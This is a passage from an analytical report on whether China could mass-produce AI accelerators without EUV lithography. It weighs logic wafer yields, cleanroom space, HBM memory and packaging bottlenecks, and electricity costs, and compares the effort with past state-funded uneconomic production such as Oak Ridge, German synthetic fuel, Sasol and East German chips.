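- If 20% of the dies work instead of 60%, two-thirds of the wafers, worth $16 billion, only make up for the extra scrap.

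The costs of scrap and extra patterning overlap a little, because the extra patterning steps cause some of the scrap. A state would reduce its subsidy more by improving yields than by making patterning cheaper.

Spending the money on the right things is harder. McGuire puts chipmaking machines at 70–80% of a factory's cost, so $3 billion of capacity includes more than $2 billion of equipment, most of it from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of factories would buy $7.3 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it from American companies, up from almost nothing in 2022. If all that equipment had been for advanced logic, it could have supplied factories making 30,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. The network also makes memory and older chips, so the real figure must be lower. But Nikkei Asia's estimate for the whole country more than a year later was still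 under 20,000, which suggests that buying machines is much quicker than getting good wafers out of them.

Construction takes time too. SMIC announced its Shenzhen project in March 2021 and planned to start production in 2022. TSMC planned to break ground in Arizona in 2021 and start production in 2024. If an advanced Chinese factory took 18 months to three years to build, one begun in January 2027 would start its first wafers between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Its first Ascend chips would follow about eight months later.

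### Why multipatterning takes more floor space

A cleanroom is a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature where machines process wafers. Without EUV, each wafer needs more exposures, and each extra exposure also requires machines to coat the wafer, develop the pattern, check its alignment, etch it into the layer below and clean off the residue.

Van den Brink counts 25 more exposures on the immersion route than on the EUV route for the seven densest layers. If each brings one more etch, a factory starting 10,000 wafers a month has to do 250,000 more etches a month, and a similar number of extra cleaning passes. An etching machine running 650 hours a month at an illustrative speed of 60 wafers an hour can do 39,000 etches, so the factory needs six or seven more machines. The extra exposures require only about three and a half more immersion scanners.

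That count excludes the spacer steps, which need deposition and etching but no exposure. It also excludes inspection, although van den Brink expected the dense layers to need about five times as many alignment measurements without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues also conclude that N+3 reaches the density of TSMC's N6, but with a process that is more complex and harder to control.

If floor space rises in proportion to the number of exposures, a factory without EUV needs 40–50% more space to make the same number of wafers. A cleanroom that could start 10,000 wafers a month with EUV could therefore start about 7,000 without it. This estimate is rough because the space needed for some machines, such as furnaces, doesn't depend on the number of exposures.

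Poor yield increases the cleanroom space a factory needs more than multipatterning does. To make the same number of good dies, a factory with a 20% yield needs three times as many wafers as one with a 60% yield, and so about three times as much equipped floor. Together, poor yield and multipatterning more than quadruple the cleanroom space needed per good die.

China can get some of the space by converting factories that make older chips. Patel and colleagues describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The United States restricted equipment sales to only one of the buildings, but the two operate as one continuous cleanroom. Huawei's partners have used a similar layout in Shenzhen, where an unrestricted company was building its cleanroom across the street from a restricted maker of advanced logic. But SMIC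 is running close to full capacity, so each older line it converts to AI chips leaves another customer short.

### Eight months from wafer to Ascend

Little's law, a basic result about queues, relates the number of wafers inside a factory to how long each one stays there:

wafers in process = wafer starts a month × months in the factory

3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits JP Morgan's estimate of eight months to make an Ascend 910C into about six months for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. The figure of about three months for TSMC covers only the wafer stage, so it should be compared with the six months rather than the eight.

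| Wafer starts a month | In process at three months | In process at six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 (one million H100-equivalents a year, 35% yield) | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 60,000 (SMIC in 2026, by Patel and colleagues' estimate) | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 (China's target) | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Doubling the number of wafers in process takes less than double the floor space, because wafers wait in sealed pods of 25 and a factory can store many of the pods near the ceiling. If a half-finished wafer is worth $10,000, the extra 300,000 wafers in the bottom row tie up $3 billion, a one-off cost that a state could easily absorb.

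Mistakes also become more expensive. If a machine used early in the process drifts out of adjustment and nobody notices until the finished chips fail their tests, the fault could affect up to 60,000 wafers at 10,000 starts a month. That is enough for 1.2 million Ascend 950s at a 35% yield. Inspection during production should catch most such faults much sooner, but SMIC is short of inspection equipment.

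The delay between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator matters most while a country is expanding production. Suppose China's advanced wafer starts rise steadily from 20,000 to 100,000 a month over two years. The accelerators finished at the end of the second year come from wafers that factories started in month 16, when the rate was about 73,000 a month. If the wafers took three months and packaging took two, those accelerators would come from wafers started in month 19, when the rate was about 83,000.

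Multipatterning probably explains only part of the extra three months. Imec thought removing the additional steps could save days or weeks. Much of the rest is probably time wafers spend waiting for busy machines or repeating steps. A state that didn't care about cost could shorten the queues by installing spare machines, but that would take still more floor space.

### Sharing SMIC's process with Hua Hong

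STEEL Team and colleagues say that the Chinese government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and its sister company Huali (HLMC). A company in an open market would rarely license its most valuable technology to its closest domestic rival, but doing so makes sense for a government that wants more chips, because a second company can put its own cleanrooms and engineers to use without spending years developing the processes.

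Other accounts differ on where the technology came from. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters report, cites four people who say that Hua Hong developed it and that Huali was preparing the process in Shanghai. TrendForce relays a report that Huali began the work in 2025 with support from SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei. heise online considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. These accounts are compatible if Huali received a licence and then had to adapt the process to its own equipment, but only STEEL Team and colleagues report a direct order from the government.

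Huawei reportedly plans to move some AI chip production to Fab 6, which Huali lists as making 28nm and 22nm chips. Because the factory already exists, the project doesn't have to wait for a new building.

If the plant started 5,000 wafers a month, in line with its target of several thousand, and used them all for the Ascend 950, it could add 600,000 H100-equivalents a year at a 35% yield. A new line's yield would probably be much lower at first, and at 12% the plant would add about 200,000. Huali gets SMIC's recipe under a licence, but its engineers still have to find and remove the defects on their own machines. The US Commerce Department has also sent letters to block equipment shipments to Huali, which could keep the plant from growing.

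### Electricity for the factory

Chip factories use a lot of electricity for pumps, plasma, cooling and air filtering, but little per accelerator. TSMC used roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2023. McGuire attributes 17 million wafers a year to TSMC, which works out to about 1,500 kWh per wafer. Advanced wafers need more than the average, and multipatterning adds steps, so 3,000 kWh per wafer is a cautious guess for N+3.

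At that rate, making 8,300 wafers a month, enough for one million H100-equivalents a year, takes a steady 34 megawatts (MW). Matching Nvidia would take 191,000 wafers a month and about 785 MW, roughly as much as one very large data centre uses.

Nearly all the electricity needed to make and use the chips goes into using them. If a wafer provides 20 finished Ascend 950s, making the logic dies for each one takes about 150 kWh. Epoch AI's projections imply that a 950DT and its share of the surrounding servers draw about 1.8 kilowatts (kW), so together they use 150 kWh in three and a half days.

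### What Horinger shows about running Ascends

The best evidence on how much power Ascends need comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images, in four steps:

1. They counted the cooling units on and around each building. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows how much power a building can support.
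2. They set aside the site's northern zone, where the buildings have too little cooling for modern AI servers. The other four completed buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what appears to be vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghosts around the fans, which means the blades were moving. Three of the four buildings were running.
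4. They filled the buildings with the chips that Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment uses 170 MW, after allowing for racks that are probably empty.

Horinger therefore uses about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's site in Tennessee has 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW each, so Huawei's hardware needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same rated speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) similarly found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's 384-chip system needed 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent to do arithmetic at the same rate.

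The newer Ascend 950DT appears to need more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to open a building at Horinger in February 2028 with about 75,600 of these chips. The building would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. These figures are projections, and the H100 comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the 950DT runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers.

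The table scales these figures up to one million H100-equivalents. It leaves out the power for cooling and assumes electricity at $56 per megawatt-hour, the 2025 price in some Chinese regions according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for one million | Electricity bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
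| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 0.85 kW | 0.85 GW | $0.4 billion |
| Ascend 910C | 2.1 kW | 2.1 GW | $1.0 billion |
| Ascend 950DT | 3.6 kW | 3.6 GW | $1.8 billion |

Using the 950DT instead of Nvidia's chips adds about $1.4 billion a year to the electricity bill, or $1,400 for each H100-equivalent. That is small compared with the roughly $40,000 it would cost to buy the two 950DTs that make up one H100-equivalent.

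China could supply the electricity. The world's largest AI data centre uses about 1,037 MW, compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Ascend chips equivalent to one million H100s would need two to four data centres of that size. China is already building on this scale. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in Inner Mongolia in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW, though planned capacity is weak evidence of how much is running today.

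Horinger's data centre buildings took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. A chip factory takes about as long, and a state can build both at once.

Epoch AI's cost figures are less useful for comparing the two countries. They work out to $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2, but about $38 million per MW at both sites, which suggests that Epoch AI applied a single rate per MW. If so, Horinger's higher cost reflects only its higher power use per H100-equivalent. At the price assumed for Huawei's chips, the accelerators for one million H100-equivalents would cost $40 billion, not including buildings, networks and cooling.

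### Which resource runs out first

Equipped cleanroom space is a tighter limit than money or electricity. Making one million H100-equivalents a year would take 8,300 to 14,600 wafers a month, or 40–75% of the advanced output Nikkei Asia reported for the whole country in early 2026. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips are made on the same production lines. With more money, the state could start building new factories at once, but they would add no output for at least two years.

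The wafers are cheap. The accelerators would cost $40 billion, a large sum, but China's government and internet companies could pay it between them, and much of it would go to Huawei and its suppliers as profit. Electricity is the least restrictive limit. Even a constant 3.6 GW would be only about 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 billion kWh that China uses each year.

For matching Nvidia, the three limits rank in the same order, but all of them become serious. The accelerators alone would cost about $920 billion a year at Huawei's assumed price, compared with about $236 billion for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips at $40,000 each. Running one year's output would take between 48 and 83 GW, or 4–7% of China's electricity, and the next year's output would need as much again. Patel and colleagues' view that China has no trouble finding power was reasonable for the clusters of 100,000 processors they were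 discussing in 2024, but it doesn't extend to tens of millions of inefficient chips every year.

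## Where extra logic wafers stop helping: memory and packaging

In 2026, the supply of fast memory limits production of Huawei's best accelerator more than the supply of logic wafers does. Chinese suppliers can provide enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, by Epoch AI's estimate. SMIC could make the logic dies for all of them in under three weeks, even if it starts only 20,000 advanced wafers a month. Extra wafers are still useful for the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to get. The bottleneck could start to shift back towards logic in 2028 if China's memory makers expand as planned.

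### Why an accelerator needs fast memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory. A 950DT reads four terabytes a second. If several 950DTs share a model and each holds 80 gigabytes (GB) of it, each takes 20 milliseconds to read its share. A user therefore receives at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

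Serving many users together makes better use of the logic, because the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. At 8-bit precision, a parameter takes one byte and requires two operations per token. The 950DT can do about 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to process about 125 tokens together to keep its logic busy. But each extra user requires memory for a record of the conversation, so a chip with too little memory can't serve enough users at once to reach that number.

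For a factory, the relationship is simpler. The 950DT needs two logic dies and four HBM stacks:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (good HBM stacks ÷ 4)

If Huawei has logic dies for a million accelerators but HBM for only 300,000, it finishes 240,000 at an 80% packaging yield. Doubling SMIC's yield would only leave more dies unused.

Patel and colleagues expected such a pile to form in 2025. They forecast that SMIC would make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 accelerators in total. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography tools.

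### Huawei's memory in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million accelerators by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. The last column below converts each row to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 1.6 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 | 340,000 |
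| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 | 40,000 |

The chips with Chinese memory add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, half the lower threshold of one million. Chips with Chinese HBM account for only about a quarter of that 500,000.

Most of the Chinese HBM comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the rest from XMC, a smaller company. Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis and assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM, all of it for Huawei.

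| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's memory wafers | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | Wafers a month for Huawei, including XMC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% | 25,500 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% | 44,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% | 75,000 |

CXMT had only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Because of the gradual ramp and this delay, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what a steady 30,000 wafers a month would give.

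The older SemiAnalysis forecast leads to a similar number. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, which is enough for 300,000 950DTs if Huawei gets 75% of the stacks and 80% of packages survive. The agreement adds only a little confidence, since both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT.

### How quickly CXMT can make more

CXMT is moving to HBM3E, a newer and faster generation. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027.

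Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who put CXMT's yields so far at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. At 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as it would at 70% to make the same amount of working memory. One of the two people said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 terabytes a second per stack, so four such stacks would give a 950DT about 3.3 terabytes a second instead of its rated four.

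Stacking is part of the difficulty. Memory makers thin the dies, run copper connections through them and bond them into a stack, which one bad layer can ruin. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work but only 69% of 12-layer ones. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 2026 chips use the 96 GB version of the 950DT because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce that version's stacks than the taller ones in the 144 GB version. The stacks in the 96 GB version probably have eight layers.

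CXMT also has a strong commercial reason to keep making ordinary memory. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The company attributed the growth to higher output and a shortage that raised prices.

A state could order CXMT to give up some of those sales. If CXMT devoted 20% of its wafers to HBM at the end of 2026, the share planned for 2028, it would have about 70,000 HBM wafers a month instead of 30,000. It would also need machines to make and stack the dies. In 2025 Patel and colleagues said CXMT had not yet installed enough of them to convert its ordinary lines, but had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy important ones from Japan. They thought older bonding machines could stack the dies more slowly without adding much cost. This route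 is also uneconomic but could work, although it would be vulnerable if Japan adopted American export controls.

### Using slower memory

Huawei avoids part of the HBM shortage with the 950PR. It uses the same logic dies as the 950DT and has 128 GB of memory, but it reads that memory only 40% as fast as the 950DT reads its own. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

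Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage that reads the prompt. The chip can process many of a prompt's tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. The 950DT can then handle decode, the stage that generates the answer and depends more on memory speed. This split saves scarce HBM, but it helps less when a system can reuse earlier results. DeepSeek, for example, reuses nearly all of its input, which leaves much less prefill to do.

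The 950PR looks more suitable for leading language models and large-scale inference than Patel and colleagues suggested in 2025, when they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for both. It has about half of an H100's arithmetic speed and slightly under half of its memory speed, so the balance between the two is similar on both chips. 750,000 950PRs have the same total memory speed as 300,000 950DTs. A state short of HBM could use 950PRs for decode as well, if it accepted slower answers, higher electricity use and more connections between chips. It would need 2.5 times as many logic dies, but extra wafers from SMIC would then add useful computing power.

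Prices suggest how much buyers value the faster memory. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that a 950PR card sold for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) in September, while Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT. The $25,000 difference includes Huawei's profit, but is about 25 times the cost of the logic silicon at a 35% yield.

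The quoted price is also nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT. At the higher price, the accelerators for one million H100-equivalents would cost about $75 billion instead of $40 billion. Two people told Reuters that the 950DT's price had risen 20–50% in two months.

### How wafers and memory can both be short

Liang and Li describe SMIC's wafers as the pressing shortage, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues say it is memory. They can all be right because the shortage depends on the chip. Phone processors and 950PRs compete for logic wafers but need no HBM. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate need only about 1,300 logic wafers a month, so memory limits their production first.

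Whether Huawei as a whole has spare logic dies depends on SMIC's disputed capacity. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article on a Chinese technology site, says that Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%. At the yields assumed earlier, Huawei's phone processors and Ascend 950s need about 12,300 wafers a month. If the 43% covers both:

- With 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues forecast, Huawei gets 25,800 and has plenty to spare.
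- With 20,000, Nikkei Asia's upper limit for early 2026, Huawei gets 8,600 and has to cut back on phones or 950PRs.

The break-even point is about 29,000 wafers a month, or 42,000 if SMIC also makes all the dies for the 910C.

Smaller designers can run short of both. Cambricon's unreleased 690 chip has two logic dies and 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage note in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. The smaller 950DT has half as much HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Yet its inventories grew from 8.2 billion to 11.7 billion yuan in the third quarter. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets the increase as an effort to secure supplies. Some of the stock could be parts waiting for a missing component, but the accounts don't show this.

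A new American rule is likely to increase the competition for wafers. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, reports that foreign factories could previously make a Chinese-designed chip at 16nm or below without a licence if they verified that it had no more than 30 billion transistors. Since 19 November 2026, the designer has needed either a licence or a ruling from American officials that the chip is not controlled. The rule affects chips for phones, cars and optical networks as well as AI. TSMC has reportedly paused affected orders.

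This weakens the earlier argument that SMIC could safely switch from phone chips to AI chips because other Chinese phone makers could buy from TSMC. If those companies lose access to TSMC, they will want SMIC's wafers too.

### Packaging

When memory is scarce, packaging yield matters more than die yield. If Huawei had only enough memory for 300,000 950DTs, raising packaging yield from 80% to 90% would give it 30,000 more accelerators, but raising SMIC's die yield would not add any.

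China has a good base in packaging. Epoch AI points to decades of experience at companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and export controls don't cover many of the bonding tools. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack memory dies for CXMT. Both companies may therefore have to expand two difficult processes at once.

Packaging will get harder because Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser. If the design and clock speed stay the same, Huawei will need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon in each package. Epoch AI treats its production estimates as upper limits because packaging or logic could run out before memory does.

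### When the limit could move

Epoch AI expects memory supply to remain the main limit through 2027 and chip performance to become increasingly important by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM is 73 times what Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and that this ratio falls to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM to grow from 2.7 times to nine times.

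The shift depends on CXMT and XMC expanding on schedule and raising their yields. Other forecasts suggest a long wait. Zhao Haijun of SMIC expects memory supply and demand to balance in mid-to-late 2028, according to a November 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9. The American memory maker Micron expects the market to stay tight beyond 2027, 观察者网 reports. Both forecasts are weak evidence about Chinese HBM, which could remain scarce after the wider market recovers.

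More memory alone probably won't create a shortage of logic wafers in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could then support about one million H100-equivalents a year, which would take 8,300 logic wafers a month at the Ascend 950's output per wafer. If Huawei redesigned its chips to use half as much memory per unit of computing power, the same HBM would support two million, which would take about 16,700 logic wafers a month. SMIC would have to supply those wafers while also making chips for phones and for 14 other AI chip designers.

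By 2030, logic could be the tighter limit. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China starts two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At a 35% die yield on a 5nm-class process, that would take 80,000 to 120,000 logic wafers a month, about as many as China's current target for all its advanced chips. Chips that did more arithmetic per area of silicon would need fewer wafers. Until memory production approaches that scale, a state that wants more top-end accelerators would gain more from investing in HBM yields and stacking machines than in another logic factory.

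## States that paid for uneconomic production before

Governments have often paid for production that a private firm would have rejected, and some got the quantities they wanted. The United States separated uranium for its first atomic bomb in a plant it largely shut down soon after the war. Germany and South Africa made petrol from coal when imported oil was much cheaper. East Germany and the Soviet Union did worse with microchips, because Western chips kept improving while the two countries tried to catch up. An AI chip programme would resemble the coal-to-petrol programmes if it aimed for a basic domestic supply, but trying to keep up with Nvidia would make it resemble East Germany's chip programme.

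Five questions help in comparing the cases:

- Did the state need a fixed quantity, or one that kept growing?
- Could it make up for crude equipment by running more of it?
- Could it import what it couldn't make?
- Did the process improve with practice?
- Was a rival improving the product in the meantime?

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

In September 1942 the leaders of the American bomb programme decided to build a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. It would use calutrons, magnetic separation machines that had produced only tiny amounts in a laboratory. The US Department of Energy puts the total cost up to the end of 1946 at almost $573 million, including $303 million for construction. One of the project's leaders, quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), recalled that construction was first estimated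 at $12–17 million, soon raised to $35 million, though for a much smaller plant.

The engineers got the output they needed by running many calutrons at once. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Y-12 Plant* lists 1,152 calutrons, and running them took almost 22,000 people at the peak. Other plants at Oak Ridge did part of the processing before the material reached the calutrons.

The magnets needed huge amounts of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the Treasury lent the plant 14,700 tons of silver in its place. Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* values the silver at $600 million, more than the plant cost. The plant returned all but 67 tons after the war. Few private companies could have solved a shortage this way. The American government could because it already owned the silver, but China has no similar reserve of HBM or Zeiss lenses.

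The Y-12 plant produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Another method, gaseous diffusion, then proved more efficient, and the government had dismantled most of the calutrons by the end of 1946. The workforce fell from 22,482 in August 1945 to 2,440 in May 1947, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 through the decades*.

This was an easy case for ignoring cost, for two reasons. First, the amount of uranium an American bomb needed did not depend on German progress, though American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Second, the expensive method had to last only a few years, because the United States was building its replacement at the same time. China could likewise use immersion lithography as a stopgap until it has its own EUV machines, but it would probably have to wait until at least the end of the decade.

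### German petrol from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but little oil. Around the First World War, its chemists developed hydrogenation, which turns coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen at high pressure. Krammer (1978) reports in *Fueling the Third Reich* that imported fuel was several times cheaper. The Nazi government therefore raised the duty on imported petrol to about 271 Reichsmarks a ton by the end of 1936, guaranteed prices for the chemical company IG Farben, and made coal companies pay for new plants. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, the industry might have collapsed without its special relationship with the government.

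In 1936 Hermann Göring took charge of a plan to make Germany completely independent in fuel within 18 months. He expected production of natural and synthetic fuel to rise from 1.4 million tons that year to 4.3 million in 1940. Steel, iron and workers ran short. Planners cut the target by 15% in 1938, and output in 1940 was about 5% below the reduced target, or roughly 3.5 million tons. That was four-fifths of Göring's goal and two and a half times the 1936 level. If China did as well against its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, it would make about 80,000 a month.

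Germany's synthetic fuel output peaked in early 1944 at more than 124,000 barrels a day, according to the Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research*. At about seven barrels to the ton, that is a little over six million tons a year, or under 4% of the 164 million tons of oil that the United States produced in 1939. Yet synthetic plants supplied more than 92% of Germany's aviation petrol during the war and half of all its petroleum, so even a small output compared with a rival's can matter a lot to a country with few alternatives. Huawei's computing output is, by coincidence, a similar share of Nvidia's.

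*Between ‘Artificial Economics’ and the ‘Discipline of the Market’* (Sparks, 2016) says that German synthetic fuel never reached significant levels. That seems too harsh. By Krammer's figures, synthetic products made up 4.1 million of the about 12 million tons of oil in all of Axis Europe in 1941, or roughly a third.

German engineers solved some of the hardest problems before the large expansion began. In *Germany’s Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, Stranges gives much of the credit to catalysts from the late 1920s that resisted the sulphur in coal. Germany also got important technology from abroad while it still could. IG Farben said in 1944 that it could make tetraethyl lead, an additive for high-quality petrol, only because American companies had set up plants in Germany shortly before the war. China did much the same when it bought ASML scanners before export controls tightened.

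Unlike a Chinese AI chip, Germany's synthetic fuel worked as well as the product it replaced. Hydrogenation made high-grade aviation petrol, and foreign oil companies could not make it obsolete by selling a version twice as good every two years. But the plants could not keep up with wartime demand. The army's petrol use reached a record 268,000 tons in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

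The industry also depended on a few large sites, which Allied bombers attacked. In February 1945 Germany made about a thousand tons of synthetic aviation petrol, 0.5 percent of the early 1944 level. After the war the Allies banned production, arguing that Germany had better economic uses for its coal. By then the country had made about 21 million tons of synthetic fuel since 1939, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*.

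### Sasol in South Africa

South Africa founded the state company Sasol in 1950 to make fuel from coal, more than a decade before sanctions over apartheid became a serious threat to the country's oil supply. The first plant started up in 1954, but according to Sparks, it had severe technical problems until the end of the decade. Sasol missed its production targets, and members of parliament and the press attacked the cost. Its managing director, Etienne Rousseau, admitted that the company would have been in great trouble under a less patient government.

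Rousseau wrote in 1962 that oil from coal required "artificial economics and Government protection". Motorists paid a levy to support Sasol, and tariffs let it charge the same price as importers even though its petrol cost more to make. The government also made foreign oil companies sell Sasol's petrol at their filling stations.

Even so, cost still limited how far the government expanded production. It shelved plans for more plants in 1960 because oil was cheap, and Rousseau himself advised buying crude oil in bulk and storing it. A senior official had pointed out in 1942 that stockpiling was cheaper.

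South Africa's government ordered a second coal-to-fuel plant after the oil price jumped in 1973, and a third after the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off the country's main oil supplier. To save time, engineers made the third plant an exact copy of the second. Sparks estimates that fuel from coal went on to provide roughly 30% of the country's petrol. The South African National Treasury's *T Manuel appoints task team to assess fiscal regime applicable to windfall* (2006) puts the synthetic fuel industry's share of domestic liquid petroleum sales at 35–40%.

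South Africa kept subsidizing Sasol after sanctions ended. Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* reports that the government paid Sasol whenever crude oil fell below $23 a barrel, a threshold it later lowered to $18. The South African National Treasury's *Treasury on task team report on windfall profits in liquid fuels* cites 3.73 billion rand of tariff protection in one period. But by 2007 oil was so expensive that government advisers wanted to tax Sasol's excess profits.

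Sasol is the best precedent for a state making an uneconomic process last, but luck played a part. The process became profitable largely because its competitor, crude oil, became more expensive. Computing has instead become cheaper, since each generation of Nvidia chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Export controls partly shield Huawei from competition with Nvidia inside China.

### East German and Soviet chips

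In 1977 the East German leadership learned that its microelectronics industry was up to nine years behind the world's best. It spent billions of marks trying to catch up, partly because the country's machine tools would not sell in the West without modern electronics. *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three histories of East German technology, reports that semiconductor output rose by almost 800% in eight years. But the industry was still seven or eight years behind the United States, and East Germany's share of the world microelectronics market halved during the 1980s, to 0.4%.

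Judging by East Germany's market share, world production grew about 18-fold while East Germany's grew ninefold. This is a rough estimate, because changes in prices and product types also affected market share. McGuire forecasts a similar pattern for Huawei, with the company making more chips every year but falling further behind Nvidia.

A constant lag in years also means a large gap in performance. If the capacity of the best chips doubles every two years, a country seven or eight years behind has chips with a sixteenth to an eleventh of that capacity.

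In September 1988 engineers presented East Germany's first one-megabit memory chip, the U61000, to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), the research centre in Dresden made only small quantities, and each chip would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was already developing a four-megabit version. The U61000 showed that East Germany could make such a chip, but not that it could make enough of them.

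Park writes in the German weekly Jungle World that East Germany could not have made the U61000 chip without computers, equipment and ceramic housings bought from Western suppliers through countries such as India and Vietnam. East German intelligence had also obtained Toshiba's design, although Park calls it a rumour that the U61000 was a copy.

East Germany hoped to share the work with its allies, above all the Soviet Union, which also copied Western chips. A paper for the East German Politburo, in Chronik der Mauer's *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (1988), lists 84 types of equipment needed for the one-megabit chip. East Germany was to make 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other allies seven, which left 15 with no maker in the bloc. The paper also reports that in 1987 the Soviet Union delivered only 60% by value of the electronic components it had promised.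 Over six years, East Germany had also spent hard currency worth 481 million West German marks on components from outside the bloc. These figures cover only a small part of the Soviet industry, but they suggest that its much greater size did not solve the shortage of equipment and components.

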